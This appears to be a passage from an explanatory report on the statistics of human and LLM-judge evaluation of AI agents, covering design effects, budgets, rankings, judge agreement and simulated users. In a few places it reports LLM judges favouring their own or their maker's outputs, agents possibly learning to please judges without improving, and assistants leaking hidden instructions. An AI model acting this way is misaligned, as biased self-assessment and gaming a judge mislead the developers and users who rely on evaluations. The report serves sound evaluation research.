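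Repeated votes from the same rater call for a second adjustment, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per rater and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. If 60% of votes favour B, a ρ of 0.05 means that individual teachers' rates of choosing B have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

Suppose the school expects a 60% preference, 25% ties, 20 votes per rater and a ρ of 0.05. Ties raise the number of votes needed from 194 to 259. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the number to about 505, so the school needs 26 teachers. This is slightly cautious, because only about 15 of each teacher's 20 votes will name a winner. Using 15 for m gives 440 votes from 22 teachers. But nobody knows ρ exactly in advance. If it were 0.10, the first calculation would require 38 teachers.

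Asking the same 26 teachers for more votes helps less and less:

| Votes per teacher | Total votes | Equivalent number of independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 179 |
| 20 | 520 | 267 |
| 40 | 1,040 | 353 |
| 100 | 2,600 | 437 |

However many votes the 26 teachers cast, the total can never be equivalent to more than 26/0.05 = 520 independent votes. Extra votes make the estimate of these teachers' preferences more precise, but they don't show whether other teachers would agree. In the comparison of GPT-5's short stories with GPT-4o's, the differences between readers correspond to a ρ of about 0.11. Each reader's votes could therefore be equivalent to at most about nine independent votes, and all seven readers' votes together to about 65.

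The same formula applies to scenarios, with m as the number of votes per scenario. A thousand votes on one conversation about fractions would show which tutor handled that conversation better, but the school would still know little about other topics. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* works out the extreme case, in which all votes belong to a single cluster. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes would give 90% power to detect a 55% preference, because the test needs 1,051 independent votes and the cluster could never be equivalent to more than 1,000.

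Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated how much ignoring repeated raters understates the number of ratings a test needs. They simulated tests of two models by resampling human ratings of toxic comments, where each batch of 20 comments had been rated by the same people. The second model was a copy of the first with 30% of its responses scrambled. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures, and from 500 to 1,000 on three others. These increases are rough because the researchers tried only a few totals, none between 1,000 and 2,500. The simulation scored models on how well they matched human ratings instead of comparing them directly, but repeated raters make ratings dependent in the same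 way in both kinds of test.

### Dividing a budget

An organiser can spend extra money on new raters, new scenarios, new match-ups or more reviews of existing match-ups. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends first estimating how much of the variation comes from each source, since adding test items doesn't help if the problem is disagreement between raters.

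Suppose that 5% of the variance in votes comes from differences between reviewers, 5% from differences between scenarios, and 20% from differences between match-ups on the same scenario, because some role-plays happen to suit B. The other 70% is noise in individual reviews. With R reviewers, S scenarios, C match-ups and K reviews of each match-up, the variance of B's share of the votes is approximately

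0.24 × (0.05/R + 0.05/S + 0.20/C + 0.70/(C × K))

where 0.24 is p(1−p) for a 60% preference. A school has 10 reviewers, 20 scenarios and 100 match-ups with one review each, which gives a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. It can spend another $2,000 in one of four ways:

| Purchase | Assumed price | New standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more scenarios, with the number of match-ups unchanged | $100 per scenario | 6.0 points |
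| 25 more match-ups | $60 for role-play and $20 for a review | 5.9 points |
| 20 more reviewers, who share the existing 100 reviews | $100 per reviewer for recruitment | 5.6 points |
| A second review of every match-up | $20 per review | 5.6 points |

If the school buys the second reviews and then has another $2,000, it should spend it on 20 new reviewers. They would lower the standard error to 4.8 points, while a third review of every match-up would lower it only to 5.3. The best purchase also depends on the starting design, because with five scenarios instead of 20, scenarios would have been the largest source of error.

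There is a simple formula for choosing between new match-ups and more reviews of each one:

K = √[(cost of a match-up / cost of a review) × (review noise / match-up variance)]

With these prices and variances, K = √(3 × 3.5), or about three reviews per pair, close to the average of 3.2 in Google's tutoring arena. If software produces the two answers for a dollar, K is less than one, so each pair should get one review and the rest of the money should be spent on new pairs.

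Evidence from machine translation, where new items are also easy to obtain, supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and sampled from them to simulate studies. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings of the translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. The paper also recommends giving all raters equal workloads, so that a fast rater with unusual tastes doesn't dominate the result. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which studied emotion labels on conversations, found in simulations that spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings tested.

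Other researchers recommend many more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten responses per item were often too few, and that the best use of a fixed budget was sometimes to collect as many as 100. The recommendations conflict mostly because the tests are meant to measure different things. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more than ten raters per item for checking whether a model reproduces the full range of human opinion, but more items for checking whether it matches the majority. A win rate is an average over many match-ups, so a test meant only to identify the better agent should usually use more match-ups rather than more raters per match-up. A developer who wants to know whether therapists disagree about an answer to a particular parent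 needs many therapists to read it.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also tested a two-stage approach, which samples every type of question lightly and then concentrates on the types where the systems differ most. This gave no advantage on Arena votes. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still far too low. Concentrating on those types also changes the mix of questions, which changes the win rate.

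### What published tests could detect

Card and colleagues warned in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that many experiments on language systems were too small, and small tests remain common. The preference study in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), for example, had 30 pairs of texts, each judged by one person. The table shows the smallest preference that tests of various sizes could detect with 80% power if all votes were independent.

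| Test | Votes per pair of systems | Detectable with no ties | Detectable with 25% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena, Wu and colleagues | about 24 | 77% | 81% |
| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* | 30 | 75% | 78% |
| CounselPlex, Kim and colleagues | 100 | 64% | 66% |
| Two general models, Feng and colleagues | about 140 | 62% | 64% |
| OpenEvidence and one general model, Feng and colleagues | about 250 | 59% | 60% |
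| Role-players, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* | about 330 | 58% | 59% |
| Reviewers, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* | about 1,080 | 54% | 55% |

CounselPlex won 61% of the votes that named a winner. If the true rate were 61%, a test of this size would reach significance only about half the time, even with independent votes. The figures for Google's reviewers are also too optimistic, because about three reviewers judged each match-up. If two reviews of the same match-up had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,080 votes would be about as informative as 750 independent ones, and the smallest detectable preference would rise from 55% to 56%. That is still well below the 61% who preferred Gemini to ChatGPT-4o.

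The numbers for MedArena describe direct comparisons of two models. Its Bradley–Terry ratings are more precise because they also draw on indirect comparisons.

### Pilots

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggests running a small pilot to collect 30 to 100 non-tied votes, then using the leading system's margin over 50% to set the size of the main test. In its example, one system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the main test needs about 731 votes for 90% power.

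A pilot of 50 votes can't estimate a lead precisely enough to set the size of the main test. If one agent wins 56% of those votes, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%. If its true share is 70%, 66 votes would be enough to detect the lead, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. An organiser who relies on the pilot's lead may therefore abandon a worthwhile test or run one that is far too small.

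The size of the main test should depend on the smallest difference that matters. Even a 50-vote pilot will show roughly how common ties are, how long a match-up takes and whether teachers understand the question. It gives little information about ρ, so the organiser should calculate the sample size for several plausible values of ρ.

### Looking at results early

Checking the votes as they arrive and stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05 can save money on professional raters, but each extra check raises the chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, two equally good agents will show a significant difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

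Clinical trials can test their results early if they use stricter significance thresholds. With one test halfway through and another at the end, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below 0.029 both times. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a p-value below about 0.005 at halfway and about 0.048 at the end. Both rules keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

To keep 80% power, Pocock's rule increases the maximum number of votes by 11%, and O'Brien and Fleming's by about 1%. If the true preference is the one the test was designed to detect, Pocock's rule will stop the test halfway about 46% of the time, and O'Brien and Fleming's about 21%. Pocock's rule therefore needs fewer votes on average, but more if the test runs to the end.

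With 26 teachers, the organiser could check the results once 13 have finished all their match-ups. Checking when every teacher has done half of theirs would give the same number of votes but more than half of the information, because the design effect is smaller with fewer votes per teacher. The thresholds above assume exactly half of the information. The plan can also allow the organiser to stop halfway if the lead is negligible, which doesn't increase the risk of a false positive. When a test stops early because of a large lead, the observed lead will tend to be larger than the true one, for the same reason that small tests exaggerate.

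### Ranking several systems

Five tutors form ten pairs, so the school would have to collect 2,590 votes to get 259 for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model needs fewer because it also uses indirect evidence from other pairs. If k tutors are of similar strength and each pair gets the same number of votes, the total is about k − 1 times the number needed for a single pair. Five tutors therefore need about 1,036 votes, before any allowance for clustering.

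Correcting for ten comparisons increases the number of votes needed. If each pair must pass a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, it needs 330 non-tied votes instead of 194, and the total for five tutors rises to about 1,760.

The school could instead compare its current tutor with each of the four others and skip the remaining six pairings. With 1,036 votes, both designs estimate the current tutor's lead over each rival equally precisely, but using all the pairings halves the variance of the estimated differences between rivals. If the school mainly wants to know whether to replace its current tutor, direct comparisons are safer because they don't rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

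Ranking systems usually takes fewer votes than measuring how much they differ in quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) resampled Arena votes on 23 pairs with a clear winner. For 15 of those pairs, 25 votes reliably identified the winner. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated the ranking of 24 systems by people who each made 30 comparisons. The simulated tests recovered the ranking 87% of the time with 60 people and 92% with 80. Eighty people would cast 2,400 votes, or about nine per pair. These results depend on the quality differences assumed in the simulation, and systems of nearly equal quality would need far more votes.

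The number of raters needed also depends on how stability is measured. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* counted a ranking as stable when its rank correlation with the final order was at least 0.95. The ranking of seven speech systems reached this threshold with about 100 raters, but the ranking of five took about 200. The five-system ranking faced a stricter test, because swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven.

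## Agreement with LLM judges and benchmarks

Because expert votes are expensive, many developers use LLM judges instead. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) is an early paper proposing this method. Han and Kim paid about $157 for some 60,000 such verdicts, whereas Hwang and colleagues' experts cost about $25 for every three comparisons. Benchmarks are another cheap substitute, and those with right answers need no judge. Neither is much use for choosing between agents unless it leads to the choice professionals would have made.

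### Agreeing on conversations and agreeing on systems

Item-level agreement is how often an LLM judge and an expert give the same verdict on the same match-up. System-level agreement is how closely their rankings of the agents match. Either can be high while the other is low. A developer who wants to find the conversations in which an AI tutor failed needs high item-level agreement, while a school choosing between tutors needs high system-level agreement.

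Suppose teachers prefer tutor B to tutor A in 52 of 100 match-ups. An LLM judge agrees with them in 94 and picks A in the other six, where they picked B. Item-level agreement is 94%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.88. But the judge prefers B in only 46 match-ups, so its overall preference is the opposite of the teachers'.

Suppose teachers prefer B in 70 of 100 match-ups, and the judge also picks B in 70 but chooses them at random. The two will agree on about 58 match-ups, as expected by chance, so kappa is about zero. The judge gets the overall winner and margin right but is useless for finding B's bad conversations.

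A judge that makes many random mistakes can rank agents better than one that makes a few mistakes that all favour the same agent, because random mistakes cancel out in a win rate instead of adding up.

### Kendall's tau and ranking accuracy

Kendall's tau measures system-level agreement between two rankings. The analyst counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

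*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports tutoring results for five models that Google also ran on automated tests. One was a public Khan Academy benchmark that measures how accurately a model identifies mistakes in mathematics. Another measured how accurately models applied official grading rubrics to 2,000 short answers written by students in Ghana.

| Model | Experts' ranking for tutoring | Mistake identification | Short-answer grading |
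|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 (tied) | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 (tied) | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 78.4% | 76.3% |

Five models form ten pairs. The experts' ranking and the mistake-identification scores agree on seven of them. They disagree on two, because the experts placed ChatGPT-4o above Claude and o3, which both identified mistakes more accurately. The remaining pair, Claude and o3, is tied in the experts' ranking. So

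tau = (7 − 2) / 10 = 0.5

Tau-b, a common variant that adjusts for ties, gives 0.53. This is weak evidence that the benchmark tracks good tutoring, since a random ordering of the five models would match the experts at least this well about one time in six.

Short-answer grading matches the experts better: eight pairs agree, none disagree and two are tied, giving a tau of 0.8. A random ordering would do as well about one time in 30. But Google reported three such tests, and each additional benchmark makes it more likely that one will match by luck. With only four systems, there are 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

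The result also depends on which benchmark score the analyst uses. The mistake-identification figures combine right and wrong answers. On the wrong answers alone, Claude beats Gemini by 80.7% to 80.1%, and tau falls to 0.3. Google noted that the gaps between the best models were narrow and called for harder benchmarks.

A better benchmark of this kind would still miss much of what the experts were judging. A tutor can notice that a child has ranked a quarter as larger than a third and then simply give the child the answer. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) tested programming assistants that had to ask a user what they wanted, and found no clear relationship between how many tasks an assistant completed and how natural it was to talk to.

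One weakness of tau is that it weights every pair equally, even pairs the human raters couldn't separate. If teachers prefer tutor C to tutor D by 51% to 49%, ranking D above C lowers a judge's tau as much as ranking the worst tutor above the best. Ranking accuracy avoids this by counting only the pairs of systems whose human ratings differ significantly. It is the share of those pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the humans.

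King and Flanigan used this measure to check an LLM judge against human ratings of 360 conversations with 12 assistants. On naturalness, the judge's weighted kappa with the human ratings was 0.70, and it correctly ordered all 42 pairs that the humans clearly separated. On coherence, meaning whether the assistant's messages led logically towards solving the task, kappa was 0.51, but the judge ordered 43 of 51 pairs correctly.

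High accuracy in ranking assistants may only mean that the differences between them were easy to see. Some of these assistants repeated parts of their hidden instructions to the user, and others never replied in a quarter or more of their conversations. The measure also excludes close pairs by design, and successive versions of the same tutor are often close. More human ratings make the test stricter, because smaller differences become significant and more of the difficult pairs count.

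### LLM judges on the physicians' match-ups

Feng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of LLM judges with professionals. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same pairs of answers their physicians had compared, in random order and with the systems' names removed. The judges answered the physicians' five questions on the same five-point scale. The table shows how closely each judge's rankings of the four systems matched the physicians'. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs of systems that the judge and physicians ranked in the same order, which would average 50% for a judge that ranked at random.

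| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 40% |
| Panel of all three | −0.07 | 47% |

According to Feng and colleagues, the judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. If two rankings of four systems have the same leader, at least three of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau can't be negative. GPT-5.5 and the panel both have a negative average tau, so each must have disagreed with the physicians about the best system on at least one question.

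The likely cause is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It was especially strong in GPT-5.5, which physicians had ranked last on every question, and it was strongest on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this. A model that has learned an outdated drug dose will write that dose in its answer and will probably rate it as correct when judging the answer later. For the same reason, self-preference would be hard to remove by changing the prompt.

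The LLM judges also showed larger margins between systems than the physicians did. Some of this difference may come from the judges' instructions, which told them to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable" answers, whereas the physicians had an "about equal" option. Fewer ties widen the gap between wins and losses even if the judge's preference between the two systems is no stronger.

These tau values are imprecise. On accuracy, for example, physicians rated Claude only 0.6 points above Gemini, so a judge that reversed the two lost a third of a point of tau over a difference the physicians hadn't established. The judges also had little time for reasoning and no examples of expert verdicts, and a carefully tuned judge might do better. But replacing the physicians with the panel would have produced a ranking about as accurate as a random one.

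The two clinician studies had different winners on HealthBench questions, and the experiment makes NYU's use of LLM judges seem less likely to be the whole explanation. LLM judges mostly favoured OpenEvidence too when they compared answers in pairs. However, most of those pairs came from OpenEvidence's own queries, and the NYU judges scored answers instead of comparing them.

### Five judges and the public's votes

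Researchers often say that LLM judges disagree with people on many individual items but still rank systems in much the same order. In November 2026, Han and Kim published a preregistered test of this claim. They had five models judge 4,000 match-ups between nine chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The human verdict on each match-up was one vote by a member of the public, so the study measures agreement with the public's preferences, not with professional judgment.

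Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. If it picked a different answer the second time, the researchers recorded a tie. The table omits Spearman's correlation, which showed the same pattern.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs of chatbots in the opposite order (of 36) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 14.9% |
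| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 22.1% |

The median kappa was 0.22. The median tau was 0.67, though the researchers had expected it to exceed 0.8, so the popular claim held for two of the five judges. The low kappas are partly an artefact of excluding match-ups that the voter had called a tie, which made every tie called by a judge count as a disagreement. This exclusion has little effect on the comparison of rankings.

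The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small, cheap Haiku did. They may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation, which would be a reason to prefer them as judges of medical answers, but the study didn't test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

Rankings of nine systems can't show whether a judge's errors are random or biased. Every judge's tau was within the range that random errors would produce. Han and Kim found the bias only by comparing the judges' scores with the voters' scores for each company's models, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Flash-Lite, a Google model, scored Google's chatbots 0.16 higher than voters did, and Opus, an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's 0.10 higher. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, scored Anthropic's chatbots 0.10 lower. Luna, from OpenAI, scored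 Anthropic's chatbots 0.25 higher than voters did and OpenAI's slightly lower. Using a judge from a company with no agent in the test is a sensible precaution, but that judge can still be biased.

#### How many verdicts a judge needs

Han and Kim tested whether collecting more LLM verdicts, which are cheap, can make up for a poor judge. They used 23 pairs of chatbots where voters favoured one by at least 60 to 40. They drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 match-ups and recorded the smallest size at which at least 95% of samples pointed to the voters' favourite.

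| Source of verdicts | 25 enough | 50 needed | 100 needed | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than the voters did, because their individual verdicts were less noisy. A hundred verdicts from Luna were not enough for most pairs. If a judge picks the wrong chatbot in 55% of match-ups, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A developer therefore needs some human votes to find out whether a judge is poor, and a different judge if it is.

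#### What a second judge adds

A developer without human votes might instead check one judge's conclusions against those of a second judge from another company. In this study, this helped only when one of the judges was bad. Voters had a statistically significant preference in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified the favourite in 22 of them and were wrong on the same pair, so requiring both to agree changed nothing. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. Keeping only the conclusions that Haiku confirmed left eight, of which seven were right, but it also left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion.

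When two judges agree, the developer can't tell whether they are both right or share a bias. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than the best two judges alone.

Bias shared by LLM judges is hard to distinguish from voter error. Among the match-ups where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8%, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. Han and Kim point out that careless voting would produce the same pattern, since three good judges would all disagree with a careless vote. They also cite an analysis by Arena's team in which twelve models judged 1,460 match-ups. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. One vote per match-up is not enough to determine how much of that disagreement is voter error. Having several experts rate each match-up would help, which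 is one advantage of a small professional panel over a large public one.

### Where judges agree better with people

Some studies of counselling report much closer agreement. In *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two human raters and Gemini 3 scored 522 matched counselling dialogues from three agents on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception. All three raters ranked the agents in the same order. Weighted kappa was 0.675 between the two humans, and 0.770 and 0.877 between Gemini and each human.

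The agreement on individual dialogues is stronger evidence than the matching order, because three agents have only six possible orders and a match could occur by chance. The human check was also useful because the winning agent had learned from sessions that LLM judges scored highly. A high score from another LLM judge could have meant only that the agent had learned to score well with such judges.

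Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, compared an LLM judge with ten licensed therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology student. The raters scored ten pairs of responses to clients, one by a human therapist and one by GPT-5.2, without knowing which was which. Both the experts and the judge preferred GPT-5.2's responses, and their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.86 across the five criteria. The judge's scores were much higher, with an average of 6.65 out of 7 for GPT-5.2, compared with 5.30 from the experts.

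Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for ranking, but they compared only two sources, which can be ranked in only two ways, so agreement on the order is weak evidence. The correlations may also be misleading, because they seem to pool the therapists' responses with GPT-5.2's, and both the experts and the judge scored the two groups very differently. Based on the published averages and spreads, that difference alone could produce a correlation of around 0.5, even if the judge couldn't tell a good GPT-5.2 response from a bad one. GPT-5.2's responses across the full evaluation were also nearly three times as long as the therapists', so the judge and the experts may simply have both given longer answers higher scores.

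*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* also compared only two systems. Four LLM judges from different companies all gave higher scores to the version that split a question among several specialised agents, and the two lay evaluators preferred it in 66.7% and 68.3% of pairs. All four judges found it more useful, but only one found its use of numbers more accurate. An LLM judge may therefore pick the overall winner reliably without being a reliable judge of numerical accuracy, which matters most to a hospital.

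### Comparing a judge with a second person

A fair test of an LLM judge is whether it agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other, and LLM judges often appear to do very well by that standard. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study of hotel and restaurant bookings, two LLM judges agreed with the human raters in an average of 59.0% of cases, while the humans, who were crowd workers, agreed with each other in 47.4%.

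Ties partly explain why the LLM judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. People called a tie in 22% of ratings, while one judge did so in 0.6% of pairs and the other in 7.4%. Two people who each call many ties will often do so on different pairs, and a judge that rarely calls ties avoids half of those mismatches. But even when the researchers excluded ties, the judges agreed with people 76.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65.1% of the time.

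The remaining gap doesn't mean that the judges understood the conversations better than people did. Two people's verdicts both contain random error, so their agreement suffers twice. If the raters share an underlying view and each expresses it correctly with probability p, they agree with each other with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 65.1% gives a p of about 77%. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would therefore agree with a single rater only 77% of the time. The two judges reached 76.3%, close to that ceiling, which is a good result for predicting crowd workers' preferences. The result doesn't show whether hotel managers would agree, and it excludes conversations that people considered equal.

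The low tie rates matter because they can hide customers' indifference. If 22% of customers see no difference between two booking agents but the judge always names a winner, a business might pay for an improvement that many of its customers wouldn't notice.

Averaging several raters' scores raises agreement further, because their random errors partly cancel. Suppose therapists' scores correlate with each other at 0.30, and a judge's scores also correlate with each therapist's at 0.30, so the judge is exactly as good as one more therapist. The judge's scores will correlate with the average of eleven therapists' scores at about 0.50. A report that compared this 0.50 with the therapists' 0.30 would wrongly make the judge look much better than a therapist.

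To compare an LLM judge fairly with a single therapist, the analyst removes one therapist from the panel and measures how well that therapist's scores and the judge's scores each match the average of the other ten. Repeating this for each therapist shows whether the judge agrees with the panel more or less closely than a typical member does. Kamber and colleagues appear to have compared the judge with averaged expert scores, but they report no such figure for single experts, so it isn't clear how good the judge's correlation of 0.86 is.

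### Correcting a judge with expert votes

A biased LLM judge can still be useful if a sample of expert votes shows how large its bias is. Suppose an LLM judge prefers tutor B to tutor A in 70% of 5,000 comparisons. Teachers then vote on a random 200 of them, with ties left out for simplicity.

| | Judge picks B | Judge picks A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher picks B | 104 | 12 | 116 |
| Teacher picks A | 38 | 46 | 84 |
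| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

In this sample, the judge picks B 71% of the time and the teachers pick it 58% of the time, so the judge overstates B's win rate by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from the judge's 70% win rate for B over the 5,000 verdicts gives a corrected estimate of 57%. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 69% to 71%, which is narrow but far above the teachers' rate.

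The analyst can also work from the judge's error rates, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its statistical model. When teachers pick B, the judge also picks B about 90% of the time (104 of 116). When teachers pick A, it still picks B 45% of the time (38 of 84). If p is the share of all match-ups in which teachers would pick B, then

0.70 = 0.90p + 0.45(1 − p)

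which gives a p of about 56%. The error rates may differ between topics, for example if the judge is good at assessing lessons on fractions and bad at assessing help with essays. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* therefore also allows separate rates for different kinds of output, though each rate then rests on fewer expert votes.

Correction removes the bias but doesn't necessarily save many expert votes. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, the same as the 200 teacher votes would have given alone. The judge and the teachers disagree on a quarter of the match-ups, and that disagreement adds as much noise as the extra verdicts remove. The analyst can do somewhat better by giving the judge's verdicts only partial weight. If the judge's verdicts are plentiful and have a correlation of r with the teachers', n teacher votes are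 then worth about

n / (1 − r²)

independent votes. Here r is 0.48, so 200 votes are worth about 260. Doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71, which means 85% agreement if the votes are evenly split.

Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, 2025) that this kind of correction can save at most half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

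For example, suppose a tutor answers 90% of factual questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. By the formula above, this judge saves about 39% of the expert checks. If the tutor and the judge improve at the same rate, the saving approaches 50% but never passes it. A judge that was right 99% of the time about the same tutor would save about 90%.

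The theorem applies most directly to verdicts that are right or wrong, which preferences often aren't. It is still a problem for anyone testing the newest agents, because there may be no judge clearly better than the agents themselves. Saving up to half of the expert votes is worthwhile when each costs several dollars, but experts would still have to cast the rest.

A correction also applies only to the agents that the experts voted on. A sample that compared only Google's chatbots with OpenAI's would not have revealed Luna's bias towards Anthropic's chatbots, and a correction based on that sample would have been wrong for Anthropic's.

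### Validating a judge before relying on it

A developer who wants to use an LLM judge to evaluate future versions of a tutor should decide what the judge is for and what would count as good enough before looking at any verdicts. To choose between versions, the judge has to pick the teachers' winner in every pair that teachers clearly separate, with a win difference within, say, ten points of theirs. To find failed lessons, item-level agreement matters more. The developer can see what the judge misses by testing it on a few conversations with planted errors, such as a tutor confirming that a quarter is more than a third.

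The developer then needs teachers' votes on a random sample of match-ups from the scenarios it plans to use. The sample should include match-ups between versions of similar quality, because an LLM judge that can tell a good tutor from a broken one may not help choose between two good ones. At least two teachers should vote on some of the same match-ups, because the developer needs to know how often teachers agree with each other to tell whether 70% agreement between the judge and teachers is poor or about as high as possible.

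The judge should get the same question and response options as the teachers, and see each match-up in both orders. In Han and Kim's study, swapping the order changed the verdict in 11% to 22% of match-ups, depending on the judge. The judge should also come from a different model family than the tutors and any model whose scores the developer used to train them. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, for example, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a dementia-care agent built on a Qwen model with a larger Qwen model as the judge, then used Claude for the final scores. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* named two judges from outside companies in advance and made one of them the main judge, so the researchers could not pick the most flattering result.

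A developer can adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with the teachers, as long as the judge is then tested on votes that weren't used for the adjustment. Han and Kim set aside 1,000 of their 5,000 match-ups to check their procedure and used the rest for their results. On the unused votes, the developer should compare tie rates and win differences separately for each version of the tutor, and also by answer length and subject. A judge that favours one version by 15 points and penalises another by the same amount can still have an acceptable average.

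A judge that passes still needs checking. Its maker may update or withdraw it, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that absolute scores in particular are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The tutor changes too, and if the developer trains it on the judge's verdicts, later versions may win more of those verdicts without teaching any better. The safest arrangement is to have teachers vote on a fresh random sample in every important comparison. Developers can use those votes to correct the judge's win rate and to detect when its verdicts no longer match the teachers'.

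## Simulated users and results in the field

An LLM judge replaces the reviewers but still needs conversations to score, so many developers also replace the role-player with a simulated user. They give a language model a brief like a role-player's, have it talk to the agent, and have a second model score the conversation. This costs little and exposes no pupil or patient to an untested agent.

The simulated user and the judge can each introduce errors. Suppose a tutor explains common denominators in one paragraph and the simulated child replies, "Oh, I see! So a third is bigger." The simulated user is wrong here if a real thirteen-year-old might have typed "ok" and understood nothing. The judge makes a separate error if it then praises the tutor for giving the answer away. Having people score the same simulated conversations tests only the judge. Testing the simulated user requires real people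 to talk to the same agent, with the scoring unchanged.

A good judge can't make up for a poor simulated user. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models try to sell products to two simulated customers, GPT-4o and a smaller model the researchers had trained on sales conversations. The automatic judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters who read the same conversations. But the models' scores with the two customers correlated at only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. GLM-4-9B, for example, ranked eighth in Chinese with GPT-4o as the customer and first with the smaller model. At least one of the two rankings must be misleading, and a more accurate judge wouldn't reveal which.

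### Simulated users compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When playing a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and it volunteered information that people left out. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task.

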